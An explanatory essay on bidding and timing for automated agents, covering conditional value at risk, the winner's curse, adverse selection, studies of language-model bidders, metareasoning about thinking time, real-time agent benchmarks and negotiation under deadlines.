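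One such fault occurred before the 2024 forecasting competition began, when the cable that carries power from the Hornsea 1 wind farm failed. The organisers delayed the start so that contestants could adapt, but in a real market the cutoff would not have moved. Share prices have a similar problem. *Heavy tailed distributions in closing auctions* (2020) found that extreme price changes at the close are more common than a bell curve would imply.

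Even with a perfect forecast, the rule minimises only the average loss. If there is no wind, the farm pays 750 with an offer of 25 MWh but 300 with an offer of 10, though the smaller offer earns 45 less on average. An owner short of cash could reasonably prefer the smaller offer. One common method is to limit the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, known as the conditional value at risk, and choose the offer with the best overall average that meets the limit. Here, the worst 5% are the cases where output is below 5 MWh, and the farm loses an average of 550 in them with the larger offer and 100 with the smaller.

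Even an owner who makes thousands of offers a year can't rely on good hours to offset bad ones, because calm weather can last all day. Offering 25 MWh in each of 24 windless hours would cost 18,000, so the owner has to set the limit for the whole day rather than for each hour.

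## Bidding in auctions, where winning is itself information

If an oil company wins the auction for a block, it learns that no rival was willing to pay as much. Since its rivals have studied the same rock, this suggests the oil is worth less than the company estimated. A wind farm learns nothing similar about its output when the market accepts its offer, because the output doesn't depend on whether the offer is accepted.

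Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Arco, described the problem in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971). AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* calls it the seminal paper on the subject. According to Kagel and Levin's *Winner's Curse*, the engineers claimed that companies had earned unexpectedly low returns "year after year" from early auctions of US offshore leases. Excluding the years before 1950, when land was much cheaper, they estimated that companies had earned less in the Gulf of Mexico than a local credit union would have paid.

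Their explanation was that a company tends to win the blocks it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. Even if its estimates are right on average across all the blocks it bids on, they will be too high for the blocks it wins. *On Competitive Bidding* confirmed this with a mathematical model and found that it holds much more generally. The winner's curse is the loss bidders make by ignoring this effect, so a bidder who allows for the effect can avoid the loss.

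### Correcting a bid

Suppose several bidders estimate the value of the same asset. Each estimate is off by up to 12 either way, and every error in that range is equally likely. On average, four errors divide the range from −12 to +12 into five equal parts of 4.8, so the highest error is 4.8 below the top, at 7.2. Seven errors divide the range into eight parts of 3, so the highest is 9. With n bidders, the highest estimate is too high by an average of

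12 × (n − 1)/(n + 1).

If everyone bids their estimate and the winner pays its own bid, the winner loses this amount on average. To avoid the loss, a bidder should work out what the asset is worth if its bid wins. Suppose its estimate is 100 and its rivals work out their bids in the same way. If it beats three rivals, its estimate was the highest of four, so the asset is worth 100 − 7.2 = 92.8 on average. If it beats six, the asset is worth 91 on average. Bidding these amounts would only break even, so the bidder has to bid less to expect a profit.

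The table shows the winner's average profit when every bidder subtracts the same amount from its estimate.

| Bidders | Highest estimate too high by | Profit if all subtract 8 | Profit if all subtract 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| 7 | 9.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 10.2 | −2.2 | 1.8 |

A bidder who subtracts the full 12 from its estimate cannot lose money, because no estimate is further off than that. In equilibrium, where no bidder can gain by changing its own method, bids are only slightly higher, according to EconPort's *Winner's Curse in First-Price Auctions*. Subtracting 8 is enough against three rivals but not against six, so a bidder who settled on that discount in small auctions would lose money in larger ones.

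In a sealed-bid auction, a bidder may not know how many rivals it has. Winning is evidence that it had few, since a bidder wins more often against three rivals than against six. Suppose four and seven bidders are equally likely, and the highest estimate is too high by an average of 7.2 with four bidders and 9 with seven. Averaging the two gives an expected error of 8.1, but allowing for the evidence from winning lowers it to about 7.9.

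Winning unopposed doesn't guarantee a bargain either. In the March 2026 lease sale, companies submitted 38 bids for 25 blocks, so at least 12 blocks drew only one bid. Other companies may have looked at those blocks and decided they weren't worth bidding for.

A careful bidder can also expect to lose most auctions if its rivals are careless. If the other three bidders each bid their full estimate, a bidder that subtracts 12 wins only one auction in 64 and gains an average of 2.4 when it does. No other fixed discount would earn more. If it also bid its full estimate, it would win one auction in four and lose an average of 7.2 on each win.

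An agent can make the same mistake without rivals. If it estimates the value of four equally good options, with the same errors as before, and picks the one with the highest estimate, the result will fall short of that estimate by 7.2 on average. A more accurate model doesn't always help. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model's predictions fit past data almost perfectly, yet the option it rates best is worth nothing. The model is accurate on average over past choices, but much less accurate for the extreme choice that looks best.

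### What people do in experiments

Thaler (1988) suggests a classroom demonstration in which a teacher auctions a jar of coins. The average bid will probably be well below the value of the coins, but the winning bid will be above it.

In the standard laboratory auction, each bidder gets a private estimate of the item's value and knows how far off it could be. Bidders start with some cash and have to leave if they lose it all. Inexperienced bidders earn nothing or lose money on average, and many go bankrupt, according to EconPort.

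Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, studied people who had already bid in common value auctions. With three or four bidders, equilibrium theory described the results well. With six or seven, people bid more aggressively and lost money. Kagel and Levin also report that people who had learned to avoid the curse with four bidders fell into it again with seven, as one would expect from the discount of 8. Bidders do better in open auctions, where they can see others drop out as the price rises, but what they learn there doesn't help them in sealed-bid auctions.

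Professional experience may not help much. Cohen and Li (2026) report in *Cursed Rationalizability* that construction managers who bid for real contracts did no better in the laboratory than students. They suggest that the managers relied on rules of thumb in their own trade but did not apply them in a new setting. In their account, people may correctly predict how often others will bid high or low but neglect what those bids reveal about the asset.

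People in these experiments could not lose more than their starting cash, which might have encouraged reckless bids, but the winner's curse persisted in a later experiment without this limit. People may also have overbid because they had nothing else to do. When researchers let them earn money elsewhere instead of bidding, experienced bidders largely avoided the curse in markets of three to eight people, but not in markets of twelve.

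Average profits can also exaggerate how much individuals learn. *First-Price Common Value Auctions* (Kagel, Levin and colleagues, 1989) found that bidders began to make money partly because the worst of them had gone bankrupt. Profits were still far below the equilibrium level.

Evidence from real auctions is less clear. In early offshore lease sales, companies lost money on average on leases that drew seven or more bidders. This fits the theory, but Kagel warns that such data are unreliable and often have other explanations. *Underbidding for Oil and Gas Tracts* (Martin, Pesendorfer and Shannon, 2022) found the opposite error in New Mexico oil and gas lease auctions, where companies bid too little given what the leases later proved to be worth. The companies' decisions to take part were also correlated, a possible sign of collusion. An agent should therefore check how past winners fared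 in its own market before assuming they overpaid.

### Language models as bidders

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed comparison of human and AI bidders. Its September 2026 version covers more than 1,000 auctions, with five language models and seven auction formats. The researchers told each model to maximise its expected profit and usually had three copies of the same model bid against each other.

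Some auctions had private values, where each bidder knew exactly what the item was worth to it. In others, the item had a common value that bidders could only estimate, as with an oil lease. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. With private values, a bidder learns nothing by winning about what the item is worth to it. In the first-price version tested, each of three bidders should bid two thirds of its value. In a second-price auction, a bidder should bid its full value whatever the others do, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays.

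The next table shows the percentage by which bids differed from the theoretical ones. Shah and colleagues calculated the human figures from published experiments. They measured common-value errors on a different scale, so those columns can't be compared with the private-value ones.

| Bidder | First-price, private | Second-price, private | First-price, common | Second-price, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
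| People | 24.8 | 5.6 | 47.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 8.7 | 60.0 | 40.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1 | 9.7 | 54.1 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1 | 3.0 | 59.5 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1 | 0.2 | 30.2 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2 | 54.9 | 53.7 | 32.3 |

GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly in line with theory when given the item's value, but still made substantial errors when given only an estimate. These common-value figures come from about 30 observations per auction format for every model except GPT-4o, which had more than 90.

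GPT-5-mini also failed in a way that accuracy figures don't capture. In auctions where the price rose in steps and bidders had to say at each step whether they would stay in, it stated the best strategy but never completed the procedure. The researchers therefore recorded no bids from it, and an agent that did this in a real auction would win nothing.

Shah and colleagues then varied the number of GPT-4o bidders in common-value auctions.

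| Bidders | First-price, average profit of winner | First-price, winners in profit | Second-price, average profit of winner | Second-price, winners in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

Losses grew with the number of bidders, as they do for people. In the researchers' common-value setting, the item was always worth between 20 and 29, so a bid of 20 or less could not have lost money. GPT-4o did better in second-price auctions because the winner pays the second-highest bid. In the earlier four-bidder example, the second-highest estimate is only 2.4 too high on average, compared with 7.2 for the highest.

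All five models are old. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024, and the newest, GPT-5-mini, from August 2025. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in second-price auctions with private values of up to $49. Their bids were off by an average of $0.03. When the researchers reworded the payment rule to call the payment a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In 145 cases, it correctly derived the best bid for a first-price auction instead of a second-price one. The rewording did not affect the two GPT-5 models.

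Since the bidders knew their own values, these results can't show whether the models would avoid the winner's curse. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, a 2026 conference paper, tested common-value auctions. Bidders built on ChatGPT and DeepSeek lowered their bids somewhat, but not enough to avoid losses when their estimates were high. Feedback from earlier auctions reduced the losses. The published tests don't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 make the same mistake.

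Telling an agent to think about its rivals is not a reliable remedy. Zhu and colleagues tried this with four older models in private-value auctions, and the models' average error rose from $3.16 to $3.93. A prompt that laid out the possible outcomes cut it from $3.20 to $1.29. The best bid in those auctions doesn't depend on rivals' bids, but in a common-value auction the bidder has to consider what its rivals know. *InfoBid* (Yin, 2025) gave GPT-4o bidders only partial information about their own values, and the bidders' explanations did not explicitly consider competitors. It is safer to have ordinary code calculate the correction and give the model a maximum bid.

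Simple code can also compete well in more complicated games. In *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026), seven low-cost language models and three coded programs played 242 games of auctions, bluffing and bargaining. Two programs that followed simple rules beat most of the models, which often overbid, raised their own bids or started trades when they had no money left.

### Choosing a bid from known odds

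Some advertising platforms and marketplaces tell bidders their estimated chance of winning at each price. If a bidder who pays its own bid knows what the item is worth to it, the best bid is the one with the highest value of

chance of winning × (value − bid).

For an item worth 100, a bid of 70 with a 50% chance of winning has an expected profit of 15. A bid of 90 with an 85% chance has an expected profit of 8.5.

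*Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues, November 2026) tested six open reasoning models on this task. The models had 4 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each chose from five or seven bids in 216 scenarios based on eBay prices and 216 from a simulated advertising market. The researchers stopped the models after 768 tokens (word fragments). In the eBay scenarios, wrong choices then cost 7% to 17% of the profit that a calculator's bids would have earned.

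Poor arithmetic explained little of the loss for five of the models. They often calculated the value of the best bid, ranked it first in their reasoning and then chose another. When they chose wrongly, they tended to pick the highest bid available, wherever it appeared in the list. The limit on reasoning length caused part of the problem, and five models came close to the calculator's results when they had up to 4,096 tokens.

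Khaleti and colleagues also wrote a program that compared each answer with the figures in the model's reasoning and used the calculator's bid when the two disagreed. The calculator's bids did better than those of the same model without reasoning. At 768 tokens, the models closed 42% to 85% of that gap on their own and 84% to 100% with the check. The check can catch a bid that contradicts the model's reasoning, but it would not detect the winner's curse, because a model that fails to correct its estimate can still make a bid that matches its reasoning.

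### Offers to people who know more

The same problem can arise without an auction when a buyer makes an offer to a better-informed seller. The sellers who accept are disproportionately those for whom the offer is too generous, a problem known as adverse selection.

Cohen and Li discuss a laboratory game in which a company is worth v to its owner and 1.5v to a buyer. Suppose v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the owner knows it. The buyer should expect to lose money by offering 60, even though the company is worth 75 to the buyer on average. The owner accepts only if v is below 60. In those cases, v averages 30, so the company is worth 45 to the buyer, who loses 15. For any offer up to 100, the buyer loses an average of a quarter of the offer when the owner accepts.

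Buyers who neglect adverse selection can also offer too little. If v lies between 80 and 180, the best offer is 160, partly because a higher offer attracts owners of better companies. A buyer who ignored this effect would offer only 137.5.

Zillow, a US property website, took a similar risk when it began buying homes in 2018. It used software to help set its offers, then tried to resell the homes within a few months, at prices it could not know when it bought them. On 2 November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had written down the value of its homes by about $304 million in the third quarter because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. Zillow attributed this to forecast error, and its chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices had proved much less predictable than the company had expected.

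Adverse selection is another possible explanation. Suppose a company's estimates of home values are off by up to $12,000 either way, and it offers $6,000 less than its estimate. Owners know what their homes are worth and will take up to $8,000 less for a quick sale, so they accept unless the company has underestimated the home by more than $2,000. The company's estimates for the homes it buys are therefore $5,000 too high on average, and its expected profit before costs is $1,000 per home instead of $6,000. If the whole market ends up $4,000 below its forecast, the company loses $3,000 per home.

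The total write-down doesn't separate the two causes, but comparing the homes Zillow bought with those whose owners refused its offers would help. A mistake about the whole market would make the estimates too high for both groups, while adverse selection would make the overestimates larger for the homes Zillow bought. The loss came suddenly, as very fast price growth began to slow, which fits the company's explanation better than a steady selection problem. But both causes could have contributed if owners noticed a local slowdown before the software did and became more willing to sell. An agent that makes offers should therefore record both refused and accepted offers, and measure its errors separately for each group.

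### Waiting until the last seconds

In a sealed-bid auction, rivals can't react to a bid, so a bidder gains nothing by submitting it late unless it is still learning about the asset. Timing matters more on eBay, where bidders can see the current price and respond. Each bidder there enters a maximum, and the site raises the bid only as far as needed to keep that bidder ahead. The auction closes at a fixed time, and many people bid in the final seconds, which is called sniping.

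Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels examined why bidders wait until the last moment in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (2002). One reason is that some rivals start low and raise their maximum only when someone outbids them. Suppose an item is worth 100 to one bidder and 90 to a rival whose current maximum is 60. If the first bidder enters 100 early, the rival has time to go up to 90, and the first bidder pays about 91 and gains 9. If the first bidder enters 100 in the last seconds, the rival has no time to respond, and the first bidder pays about 61 and gains 39.

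A late bid may not arrive before the close because of a slow connection or a busy website. In the example, sniping is worthwhile only if the bid has more than a 9/39 (about 23%) chance of arriving. If the rival has already entered its full 90, the price is 91 either way, so waiting only adds risk.

Bidding late can also keep a bidder's information private. If a known expert bids early on an antique, others may conclude that it is genuine and raise their own bids.

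Roth and Ockenfels show that the risk of a late bid not arriving can make waiting profitable for every bidder. Suppose two bidders each value an item at 100, and the starting price is 10. If both bid early, they push the price up to 100 and neither gains. If both wait, and each bid has an 80% chance of arriving, each bidder has a 16% chance of being the only one whose bid arrives. That bidder wins at 10 and gains 90, so each bidder's expected gain is 14.4. The seller loses because the price may be lower and there is a 4% chance that the item doesn't sell.

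Amazon's former auction site extended an auction whenever someone bid near the end, which removed most of the advantage of waiting. Roth and Ockenfels found much less late bidding there than on eBay, and the difference was larger among experienced bidders.

Shah and colleagues reproduced the contrast with GPT-4o. Three bidders competed over ten periods, and in the last period they had to act without seeing one another's final moves. Under a fixed close, the winner made its decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions, or 63%. Under a rule that extended the auction if a late bid changed the leader, this happened in 2 of 30, or 7%. The model clearly responded to the closing rule. But the simulation did not include bids that fail to arrive, so we can't tell from the result whether GPT-4o would weigh that risk sensibly.

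In an auction with a fixed closing time, an agent should measure how long its bids take to register and bid early enough for even the slowest to count. If late bids extend the auction, the agent doesn't know when it will end. The agent must either enter its maximum bid before the scheduled close or stay available to respond afterward.

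## Limiting how long an AI model thinks before it acts

A bidder that takes too long to work out its maximum will miss the auction. While an agent reasons, prices change and other buyers place orders. Thinking only helps the agent work out more fully what its existing information implies, but the delay does as much harm as an equally long wait for new information.

### When to stop thinking

Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of metareasoning*, set out the rule that an agent should keep thinking while the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the loss from delay. In the notation of *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), the value of a computation c is

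Σ P(b′ | c) max U(a | b′) − max U(a | b) − cost(c).

Here b is what the agent believes now, b′ is what it might believe after the computation, and U is the expected value of action a. If no computation has a positive value, the agent should act. Apart from the last term, this is the formula for the value of imperfect information, so a computation that could not change the agent's choice of action has no value.

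Suppose the purchasing agent could analyse old sales records instead of running a trial sale, and would predict demand correctly 80% of the time. The analysis would be worth 8, the same as the trial. If each hour of delay costs 2, the agent should do the analysis only when it takes less than four hours.

Thinking usually helps less the longer it goes on. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021) models this with an answer whose value after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), while delay costs c per second. The agent should stop when another second would add less than it costs, which happens at

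t = ln(k/c)/k.

If k is 0.5 and the penalty for delay, c, is 0.05 per second, the agent should think for 4.6 seconds. Its answer is then worth 0.90, or 0.67 after subtracting the penalty. Doubling c shortens the best thinking time to 3.2 seconds, and if c is 0.5 or more, the agent should answer at once. The time it spends working out when to stop also counts as delay.

The hard part is predicting how much a line of thought will help before following it. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) concludes that an exact calculation is impractical and uses approximations. In one, the agent considers only whether a single further step of thinking would be worthwhile. This can make it stop too early, just as judging trials one at a time can make it reject two that are worth running only as a pair. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation to include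 everything the agent could gain by continuing to think afterwards, which removes the problem in principle. But when the agent looked several steps ahead in the 2015 study, prediction errors accumulated and the results were poor.

In many automated systems, delay does no harm until a deadline, after which the system ignores the answer and carries out the fallback. The expected loss from delay is then the chance of being late multiplied by how much better the answer is than the fallback. Suppose an answer improves as in the example above, with its value measured relative to the fallback, and the deadline is 10 seconds away. Sending the answer takes between zero and four seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. An agent that stops thinking after six seconds has an answer worth 0.95 that will always arrive in time. Two more seconds of thinking would raise the answer's value to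 0.98, but half of such answers would be late, so the agent would gain only 0.49 on average.

### Late answers in a simulated laboratory

That calculation assumes that late answers are no better or worse than those given on time. Barazandeh and colleagues found that this assumption can be badly wrong. In their simulation, an AI model sees one, three or five noisy measurements of an optical fibre or a batch of quantum dots (semiconductor nanoparticles). Accepting a good sample scores 1, accepting a bad one scores −1, and rejecting a sample scores 0, minus a tiny penalty for removing it. The researchers set all the probabilities, so they could calculate the best decision exactly and measure each answer's regret (how far it fell short of that decision).

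Claude Haiku 5.5 was tested in two modes, a fast mode that answers directly and one that thinks first. Without a deadline, thinking cut average regret from 0.268 to 0.057 across 1,200 decisions. Most of the fast mode's regret, 0.189, came from asking to continue work on samples it should have accepted. The prompt listed how long each action took and when work had to stop, but the model had to work out that there was only time left for a final decision. Thinking helped largely because the model then noticed this. Setting the model to think harder brought no detectable further gain, but the time within which it gave 99% of its answers rose from 8.6 to 14.2 seconds.

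Much of the benefit of thinking disappeared when the deadline was short. In a test on 600 new samples, where the model could only accept or reject, the thinking mode gained 0.123 more per decision than the fast mode with a 60-second deadline, but only 0.005 more with a 2.1-second deadline. At 2.1 seconds, 98.8% of the fast mode's answers arrived in time, compared with 54.5% of the thinking mode's.

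A laboratory might try to predict such results by multiplying a mode's average value by the share of its answers that arrive in time. Barazandeh and colleagues show why this can fail. Suppose a model's answers are worth 0.2 more than the fallback on average, and half of them are punctual. The prediction is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. But if punctual answers are worth 0.05 and late ones 0.35, the average is still 0.2, and the system gains only 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The error is

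share on time × share late × (average value of late answers − average value of punctual answers),

which here is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075.

To measure the error for a real model, they recorded both modes' answers to another 1,200 decisions and checked which answers would have met a 2.1-second deadline. All values in the table are gains over rejecting the sample.

| Mode | On time | Average value, on time | Average value, late | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
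|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 96% | 0.050 | 0.044 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Thinking | 45% | 0.051 | 0.251 | 0.073 | 0.023 |

In thinking mode, late answers were worth about five times as much as those that arrived on time. Nearly all the on-time answers came from cases where the model could have thought first but didn't. Answers with more than 400 tokens of thinking were worth 0.53 on average, and none arrived within 2.1 seconds. The fast mode gained twice as much as the thinking mode, although thinking looked better under the simple prediction.

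Part of this error came from mixing different kinds of samples. When the researchers made the prediction separately for comparable groups, it was still about twice the actual gain. A repeat with 300 new decisions again found that late answers were worth more, but this time thinking did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. The test also can't separate the effect of thinking from that of difficulty, since the model may have thought longest about the samples where any good answer would have been valuable.

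A busy server makes more answers late. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, running on a single graphics processor, 79.2% of thinking answers met a 45-second deadline when 8 requests arrived at once, but only 1.4% did when 56 arrived. The server's total output tripled, so an engineer watching only that figure would have seen an improvement. But the server generated each answer at about half the speed, and the longest answer that could finish in time shrank from roughly 1,500 tokens to 600. Fast answers, only seven tokens long, all arrived in time under either load. A thinking limit set on an idle server may therefore be far too high for a busy one.

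For Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model than Haiku, the researchers detected no benefit from thinking and no effect of the deadline. Its regret was 0.062 in fast mode and 0.047 with thinking, and the data don't rule out a benefit of up to 0.03. Sonnet in fast mode already did about as well as Haiku with thinking, which may have left it less room to improve.

A stronger model does not always avoid the problem. One comparison of hosted models made a third of the decisions deliberately hard. With a 2.1-second deadline, Sonnet without thinking gained 0.284 per decision, out of a possible 0.476. Claude Opus 5.5, which did think, gained only 0.047, although its answers would have been worth 0.454 if all had counted. A faster version of Opus, at twice the price per token, gained the most at deadlines of four seconds or longer.

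### Games and websites that don't wait

Each laboratory sample required one decision. In a game or a live auction, a slow choice also changes the situation the agent faces next. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 30 web tasks, such as winning an auction or booking a seat before someone else does, and 20 games, such as Snake and Tetris.

They used three clocks to find out why models fail. The paused clock freezes the task while the model thinks, and the real-time clock lets the task keep running. The token clock advances the task by one second for every 64 tokens the model produces, so a model that thinks longer acts later, regardless of how fast the provider's computers are.

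In real time, GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate of any run, at 44%, and it solved 36% of the tasks in all three attempts. The table shows how running in real time affected two other models at low and high thinking settings. The figures are percentages of the 50 tasks, so each task counts for two percentage points.

| Clock | Claude Opus 5, low | Claude Opus 5, high | Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | Gemini 3.8 Flash, high |
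|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused | 62 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Token | 44 | 30 | 54 | 34 |
| Real time | 18 | 14 | 28 | 24 |

At the high setting, both models fell from 70% with a paused clock to 14% and 24% in real time. Slow computers explain only part of the drop, because both also did much worse under the token clock. More thinking helped both models when the clock was paused but hurt them otherwise. But Kimi K3 rose from 24% to 36% under the token clock when it thought more, and GPT-6 Astra did about equally well in real time at either setting.

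Tang and colleagues also had 27 people try the tasks. In the games, people succeeded in 72.0% of attempts, while the best agent managed 31.7%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. On web tasks, people succeeded in 7.3% of attempts, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The agents probably benefited from absorbing detailed instructions quickly, though people could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting. Anyone claiming that AI agents are slower or worse than people under time pressure therefore needs to specify the task.

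An AI judge sorted 2,326 of the failures by their main cause and attributed 41% to timing. In the largest group, 19% of all failures, the model thought too long. In the board game Gomoku, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move, kept rechecking the coordinates, and answered after 12.5 seconds. In another 13%, the model acted when it should have waited, or the reverse. Models with little or no room to think long made this mistake most often, so answering quickly is not enough to get the timing right.

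*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same reversal between a slow model and a fast one. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response, and Jev, a model that only picks from a list of options, took about half a second. GPT-6.1 Sol did better in five of six games when the games paused, but when they kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. Both scores are low, and no model tested averaged more than 16.6.

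Even half a second can be too long if the agent chooses its action for a situation that has passed. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when Jev saw the board, but the snake moved down before the command took effect, then turned left into an obstacle. The agent needed to choose a move that would be safe when it took effect.

### Dividing the work between fast and slow thinking

One remedy is to run a slow model and a fast one side by side. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three games. If an agent didn't choose a move in time, the game used a default, such as continuing in the same direction. The slow model kept planning while the fast model read the slow model's unfinished reasoning and chose a move before each deadline.

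| Agent | Score, most time per move | Score, least time per move | Score, easy games | Score, hard games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow only | 0.92 | 0.05 | – | – |
| Fast only | – | – | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Combined | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Combining the slow and fast models was worthwhile when the games were hard and time was short. The slow model alone was slightly better when it had plenty of time, and the fast model alone was as good on easy games. Cutting a slow model off partway worked much less well because it usually hadn't reached a usable move. In one comparison it scored 0.01, while the fast model scored 0.39. A designer who wants shorter thinking should therefore use a mode that finishes quickly rather than interrupt a slow one.

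Barazandeh and colleagues tested a simpler combination for single decisions. The system requests a fast answer and a thinking answer at the same time. It uses the thinking answer if that arrives by the deadline, uses the fast one if only that arrives, and rejects the sample if neither does. In a test on recorded answers, this gained 0.0077 more per decision than the better single mode at each deadline, but cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone. A live trial was inconclusive. Whether the extra request is worthwhile depends on the stakes, and on a busy server it may slow every other request.

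The slow thinking can also happen beforehand, as when engineers write rules for earthquake alerts. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol study Jev's failures between games, test corrections while the game was paused, and write instructions for Jev to follow. They adopted new instructions for a game only if the instructions raised Jev's score on separate practice tasks. After two rounds, Jev's average score on new tasks rose from 13.5 to 24.2, with no help during play. The average did not improve when GPT-6.1 Sol wrote instructions from the failures alone, without testing its corrections.

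### Negotiating against the clock

An agent can also run out of time in a conversation, where the other party's messages take up some of the time available. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of AI agents negotiated a job offer, including salary, holiday and start date. They had four, five or six minutes, and each message used as much time as it would take to say aloud at 150 words per minute.

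With GPT-5.1-chat-latest playing both sides, the agents reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations when they learned the time limit only at the start. The rate was 32% when each message also showed the remaining time. When the limit was on the number of messages instead of the time, 98% to 100% of negotiations ended in a deal.

The agents exchanged enough messages to reach a deal. When pairs were limited to five messages, 99% agreed. Pairs with a time limit exchanged an average of 6.7 messages but almost never agreed. The countdown didn't make their offers noticeably more generous, but it raised their odds of accepting one about sixfold. Without it, they apparently kept looking for a better deal when they should have accepted the one they had been offered.

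People often settle at the last moment. In one sample of court cases published in 1983, 70% settled within the last 30 days before trial, and 13% on the day of the trial. Agreements in laboratory bargaining also cluster near the end. Delay can be deliberate, since whoever makes the last possible offer leaves the other side to choose between that offer and no deal. But delaying works only for negotiators who know how much time is left and keep enough of it to accept an offer.

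Sehgal and colleagues did not test people, so nobody knows how many would reach a deal if they were told the time limit once and had no clock. People also miss deals under time pressure, especially when each side looks after only its own interests. The comparison shows what a good negotiator should do as the deadline nears, but not how far the agents fall short of people.

### Tracking time or acting on it

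An agent that misses a deadline may not know how much time has passed, or it may know and carry on regardless. Sehgal and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. In one test, they replaced the countdown with an instruction, repeated every turn, to act urgently because the deadline was approaching. The instruction did not include the time left, but more pairs reached a deal with it than with the countdown. Knowing how many seconds were left was therefore not enough for this model, which also had to treat that number as a reason to accept a deal.

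In another test, agents were told to estimate the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each message. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Limit stated once | Remaining time shown | Told to track time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3 | 70.3 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7 | 23.7 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3 | 35.3 | 14.3 |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better with its own estimates than with a real countdown, which suggests that it could track time but didn't do so unprompted. GPT-5-mini gained nothing from its own estimates and needed the countdown. Because the fault differs between models, designers have to test the model they plan to use. Showing the remaining time is the safest starting point, because it helped all three models. Constant reminders to hurry could make an agent settle too soon when it has hours left, so any such reminder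 should probably come only near the end.

All of these negotiators are old models. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked newer ones to work on tasks for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours, with a clock they could check. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. Running Astra and Fable in each other's software changed the results much less than changing the model did.

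An agent that has a clock can still miss a deadline if it doesn't check the time. In one run, Fable had 75 seconds to answer a question. It thought for ten minutes before checking the time, stated a plan to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. Even Astra exceeded its time limit by more than 5% in about a third of its runs, though the overruns were usually small. A small overrun hardly matters when a user asks for an hour's work, but an answer that misses a hard deadline by 5% is useless. Software outside the model therefore has to enforce hard deadlines.

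The newer models still depend on outside evidence to judge how much time has passed. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates of how long a finished task had taken were typically off by 7%. After the researchers removed timestamps and other clues from the record, its estimates were off by a factor of more than five. All three models' predictions of how long a task would take were typically off by a factor of between 2.6 and 3.8, and most were too high. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that models about to start a task overestimated how long they would take by a factor of four to seven.

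An agent that overestimates how long thinking takes may think less than it has time for. The designer can give it measured times for similar tasks, which should be more reliable than its own forecasts.

Agents are also slow to notice that they won't finish. *BAGEN* (2026) asked models partway through a task whether their remaining budget would be enough. In runs that ended in failure, the models still said yes more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their answers changed sharply only in the last fifth, when little could be done. An agent that has to recognise its own failure before it switches to a simpler plan or asks a person for help will often act too late. Fixing the time of the switch in advance is safer.

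### Leaving time to act

A decision made on time can still fail if the action takes too long. *Words to World* (2026) tested agents running in Codex and Claude Code, two widely used agent programs, in a simulated home. The agents often scheduled the right kind of action but did not get a device or room into the required state by the deadline. An agent that has to warm a room by 18:00 needs to allow time for the room to heat and for checking that the heater has come on.

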